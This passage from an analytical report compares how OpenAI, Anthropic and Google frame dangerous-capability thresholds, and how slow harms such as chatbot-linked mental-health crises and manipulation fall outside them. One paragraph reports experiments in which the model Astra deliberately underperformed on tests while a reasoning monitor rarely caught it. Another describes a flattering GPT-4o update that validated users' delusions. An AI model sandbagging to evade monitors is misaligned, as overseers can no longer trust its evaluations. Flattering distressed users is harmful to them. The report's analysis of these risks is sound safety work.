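The argument is also weaker for models that help experts, because a single capable team may be enough. Anthropic's current recommendations seem to reflect this. For AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic says a developer should guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including its chief executive.

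A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic may have been adjusting the standard to what it could achieve, since it introduced filters against biological weapons in the same month. When the change took effect, all its models were still under the lower ASL-2 standard. Both explanations could be true, as Anthropic could have had a good reason to drop a requirement that it would also have struggled to meet.

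### Did competition decide the safeguards?

Competition gives companies a reason to release models sooner and with fewer restrictions, so it cannot explain why OpenAI paused work on Astra. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Competition could help explain why OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI might have moved more slowly if no rival had been close behind, but its announcements don't give enough detail to test this.

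The evidence is better on whether OpenAI officially lowered its safeguards because of competition. OpenAI must disclose publicly if it relaxes its requirements because of a rival's model that lacks safeguards, and its August and September announcements about Astra contain no such disclosure. It therefore appears to have judged the safeguards without using this exception.

Competition explains why Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own promises, but it doesn't explain why neither sets a threshold for cyberattacks.

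Some of Anthropic's promises to strengthen safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If all rivals with highly capable models can make strong arguments that their risks are contained, Anthropic promises to match their overall protection and to delay its own models until it does. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model. This second promise applies to the risks Anthropic prioritizes. A better way to monitor misaligned models would probably qualify, but a better filter against hacking might not.

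### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

OpenAI tightened its security on 7 August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It concluded that the model was Critical more than three weeks later. Under a similar rule in 2025, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was unlikely to reach it. Anthropic acknowledged that this could require stronger safeguards long before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

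This practice accounts for uncertainty about both whether the model has the dangerous ability and how likely harm would be if it did. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that an unprotected model past the threshold would add 60 expected deaths a year. Releasing it without safeguards would add 0.2 × 60 = 12 expected deaths a year. Waiting for proof would be a mistake if adequate safeguards were not too burdensome.

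Astra's biology results show how much the burden of proof can matter. On one of OpenAI's four tests of how much the model could help novices, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Two of those tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. OpenAI says laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

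OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level for biology. Astra scored below the warning level on each of four biological design tests, so the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The closest result was 0.528 against a warning level of 0.6. OpenAI calls this level preliminary and says the levels for the other three tests were difficult to set. The tests also use harmless tasks as substitutes for designing a weapon.

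Under a strict version of the cannot-rule-out practice, four imperfect tests might not be enough to exclude Critical either. OpenAI could reply that no test can prove a model lacks an ability, so a completely strict rule would make every model Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had direct evidence of attacks on real software, while in biology the scores were low on every test. Treating the two areas differently is defensible, but it depends on how much doubt OpenAI is willing to accept, which it has not quantified.

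Showing that a model is below a threshold may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when researchers push it to, Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without monitors noticing. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11% of the time.

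OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperformed on its own initiative, but a low score is weaker evidence when a model could hide its abilities than when it could not. Companies that continue the practice will probably have to apply strong safeguards to more models, including some that turn out not to need them. They could make the labels more informative by stating whether a model has shown the dangerous ability or whether they could not rule it out. OpenAI made this distinction when it moved Astra from one description to the other.

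## Are slow or widely spread harms left out?

Slow or widely spread harms are mostly left out. California's SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries only if a single incident harms more than 50 people, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". If a chatbot's replies led to 2,400 separate deaths in a year, the total would far exceed California's figure and OpenAI's "thousands", read as at least 2,000, but the deaths would probably not count under either rule. Companies and courts have other ways of dealing with such harms, though these mostly work after a model is released.

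### One victim at a time

Three invented cases show what the single-incident requirement does. They ignore the law's other conditions.

| Harm in one year | Total | Largest single incident | Above California's figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 people die after separate conversations with a chatbot | 2,400 deaths | 1 death | No |
| Scammers use a model to steal $500 from each of 4 million people | $2 billion | $500 | No |
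| One attack kills 60 people | 60 deaths | 60 deaths | Yes |

It isn't always clear whether harms count as one incident or several. If a company sends a faulty update to all its users on the same day, a lawyer could argue that the update is a single incident, as one contaminated batch of medicine might be. Even if a court agreed, the harm would also have to come from one of the three kinds of conduct in the law, and encouraging a user's delusions is not obviously one of them.

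OpenAI's governance framework repeats the single-incident wording, but only as an example of what the framework covers. METR's example framework for the EU code doesn't use that wording in its definition of systemic risk. The definition covers large-scale harm to public health or "society at large", so thousands of separate deaths could count.

### When is a slow harm irremediable?

The "or" in OpenAI's criterion means that some slow harms qualify. An engineered disease that took two years to spread around the world would still qualify if nobody could stop it.

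Deaths linked to a chatbot are harder to classify. A single death is irreversible, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires thousands. Thousands of deaths would be severe, but they would still be left out because they would build up over months and OpenAI could change the model after the first few to prevent more.

A company can fix a harmful model only after somebody notices the problem. If a model contributed to 40 deaths a week, it would have contributed to 200 deaths if fixed after five weeks and 2,400 if fixed after 60. In March 2025 users were emailing OpenAI's executives about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or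 distress. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which carries the same New York Times report, adds that safety researchers had suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the supporting study was too small, and the company adopted the idea only months later.

### How many users are in distress?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of users who show signs of a mental health problem in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares below into numbers of people.

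| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the total. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same shares would be 840,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.8 million for each of the other two rows.

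To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations. When a sign is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If 700 of every million users showed signs of psychosis, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting the flags would give a share of 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%.

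OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and gives no error range for its estimates. It warns that the figures may change significantly and may not be comparable with later ones. A higher share next year could mean that more users are unwell, or only that OpenAI has become better at finding them.

#### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

These figures don't show whether ChatGPT makes people worse, because people who are already unwell may seek out a chatbot. Gawel (2026) reported in November, in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help such as emotional support or advice on coping. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. ChatGPT would therefore have many distressed users even if it never made anyone worse.

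OpenAI's 0.15% figure could be the same whether ChatGPT did only harm, only good, or some of each. Suppose 2.4 million users show signs of suicidal planning over a year. If the chatbot's replies led to the death of one in 1,000 of them and saved another one in 1,000, it would have caused 2,400 deaths and prevented as many.

Individual cases show how harm might happen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots, about half from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Four mention a death by suicide and five describe harm to other people. Only 32.4% report an earlier mental illness, so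 the problem may not be limited to people with a known history. But the survey's respondents already linked the harm to a chatbot, so it can't show how common such harm is or whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

Conversation length may be part of the explanation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people. Half of their conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been extremely long. If each reply has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with seven replies has a 0.7% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and one with 500 has a 39% chance. The real difference could be larger, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it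 most*.

Researchers can grade this kind of slow harm. In the coding guide for *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, the grade depends partly on how often a problem recurs. One instance every 5 to 10 messages is clearly problematic, while one every 15 to 20 may be only mild. A rule based on single incidents would miss this harm because its intensity comes from many small events affecting one person.

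### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion when Google added it?

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion, another harm that can build up gradually.

| Date | Decision | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion at four levels | Models could make persuasive content at almost no cost |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking it | It does not fit the criteria, and many of the problems need solutions from society |
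| September 2025 | Google adds a critical level for harmful manipulation | Misuse could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm |
| May 2026 | OpenAI includes manipulation in its governance framework, without tiers | The field is new, and monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand |

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category. A model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone able to sway a nation, would have been rated High, so persuasion alone could have blocked its release. OpenAI removed that barrier in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion partly to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI also pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

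Experts disagreed about the change. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an unnamed safety researcher who found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other organisations, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. Her concern is partly about the intensity of harm, but OpenAI's definition also requires thousands of victims or an enormous economic loss.

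OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The blogger thezvi concluded that only "instantaneous or irremediable" could technically exclude it. That criterion might exclude an election swung by propaganda, since the damage could take years to appear and voters could reverse some of it at the next election. But a leader who came to power that way might abolish the next election, which could make the harm irremediable. The criterion therefore doesn't clearly exclude the worst cases, and the difficulty of measuring them seems a better explanation for why OpenAI excluded persuasion.

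#### Can a developer measure manipulation?

Google has made some progress on including slow harms. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described a new level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviours "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. The change can happen over the course of interactions, so a gradual effect can count. They said the level built on research into how generative AI manipulates people.

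*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) later described nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. AI models tried to influence simulated investment decisions in one set of tasks and people's preferences for dietary supplements in another. The researchers measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether the tactics worked. Models were most manipulative when researchers told them to be, and least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a company can't assume that results from tests on investment advice apply to elections.

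These studies weaken the claim that nobody can test manipulation before release. They don't show how to estimate deaths or dollar losses from a change in supplement preference. King calls the critical level exploratory and cautions that laboratory behaviour may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

Neither company's approach to manipulation covers the mental health cases well. Google treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm, but a chatbot can encourage a lonely user's delusions without a threat actor being involved. OpenAI's governance framework describes manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. A company could do well under both approaches and still have a chatbot whose flattery leads users into a mental health crisis.

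A threshold also has little effect until a model reaches it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models were willing to persuade people on harmful topics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, but Google's had got worse, even though Google was the one that had just added a manipulation threshold. This is a rough comparison, because the study tested willingness to persuade and Google's threshold is based on ability.

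### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that smaller harms can build up to a catastrophe. This "accumulative" catastrophe differs from a "decisive" one, which comes from a single overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing power. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption weaken society's ability to recover. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then cause a collapse.

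*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could harm people gradually, even if nobody misuses a model and no model resists human control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them. The effects could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

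Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs them. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to public institutions each year, and collapse becomes likely at 100. If society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 50. If it repairs only 5%, the total passes 100 in the fourteenth year. Critics of the accumulation argument can fairly say that nobody has measured the yearly damage or the repair rate for AI, and that societies have absorbed disruptive technologies before.

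Such a process could end in harm as irremediable as OpenAI's criterion requires, so the criterion does not exclude it in principle. But developers apply a framework to one model at a time. If many models each contribute a little of the damage, delaying any one of them would do little good, which is a reason to look for remedies beyond release decisions.

### Could other rules hold back a release?

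Defenders of a narrow framework have a good case that other tools suit many of these harms better. Chatbot conversations happen constantly, so a company can study its mistakes and correct them, which it can't do with a pandemic. Victims can sue, and regulators can demand changes to a product. A narrow framework also keeps attention on the worst outcomes, which is OpenAI's reason for its high threshold.

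A capability threshold might also miss harms that depend on how a model behaves rather than on what it can do. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 27% of the time, and the October version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the 27% doesn't describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI had changed how the model behaved towards distressed users, and the improvement did not depend on making it less capable, so a capability threshold could have given both versions the same rating.

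The weakness of the alternatives is their timing.

| Measure | When it mainly applies | Can it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Before release | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI's baseline mental health tests | Before release | Possibly, but OpenAI announced no pass mark |
| Usage policies and monitoring | After release | No, but they can lead to bans or a corrected model |
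| Lawsuits and consumer law | Mostly after harm | Rarely in advance, though the fear of damages may make a company wait |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying the New York Times, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that did well in trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that the update was too flattering, but OpenAI's managers released it anyway, then withdrew it after a public backlash. By contrast, when OpenAI judged in 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its framework required stronger safeguards.

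The old persuasion category probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because it measured how well a model could change people's minds, and the update's main fault was agreeing with what they already believed.

Monitoring also has limits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Automated tools can help, and OpenAI has tested safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Legal pressure has grown. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health, and that 42 states demanded safeguards against "delusional outputs". These efforts may well make the next model safer, but they don't require a company to show that a model is safe before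 releasing it.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It could go further by refusing to release a model that does clearly worse on these tests than its predecessor. On a test of 1,000 conversations, a score of 92% has a sampling error of about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, so a fall of five points would be unlikely to be due to chance. *DelusionEval* uses real conversations with many turns, so a similar rule based on it could cover the long exchanges where safeguards are weakest.

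A fixed pass mark would be harder to defend because clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A score of 95% would therefore depend heavily on who did the marking. Using the same markers to compare two models would avoid much of that problem, but a company could then keep releasing models that were no worse than a bad one.
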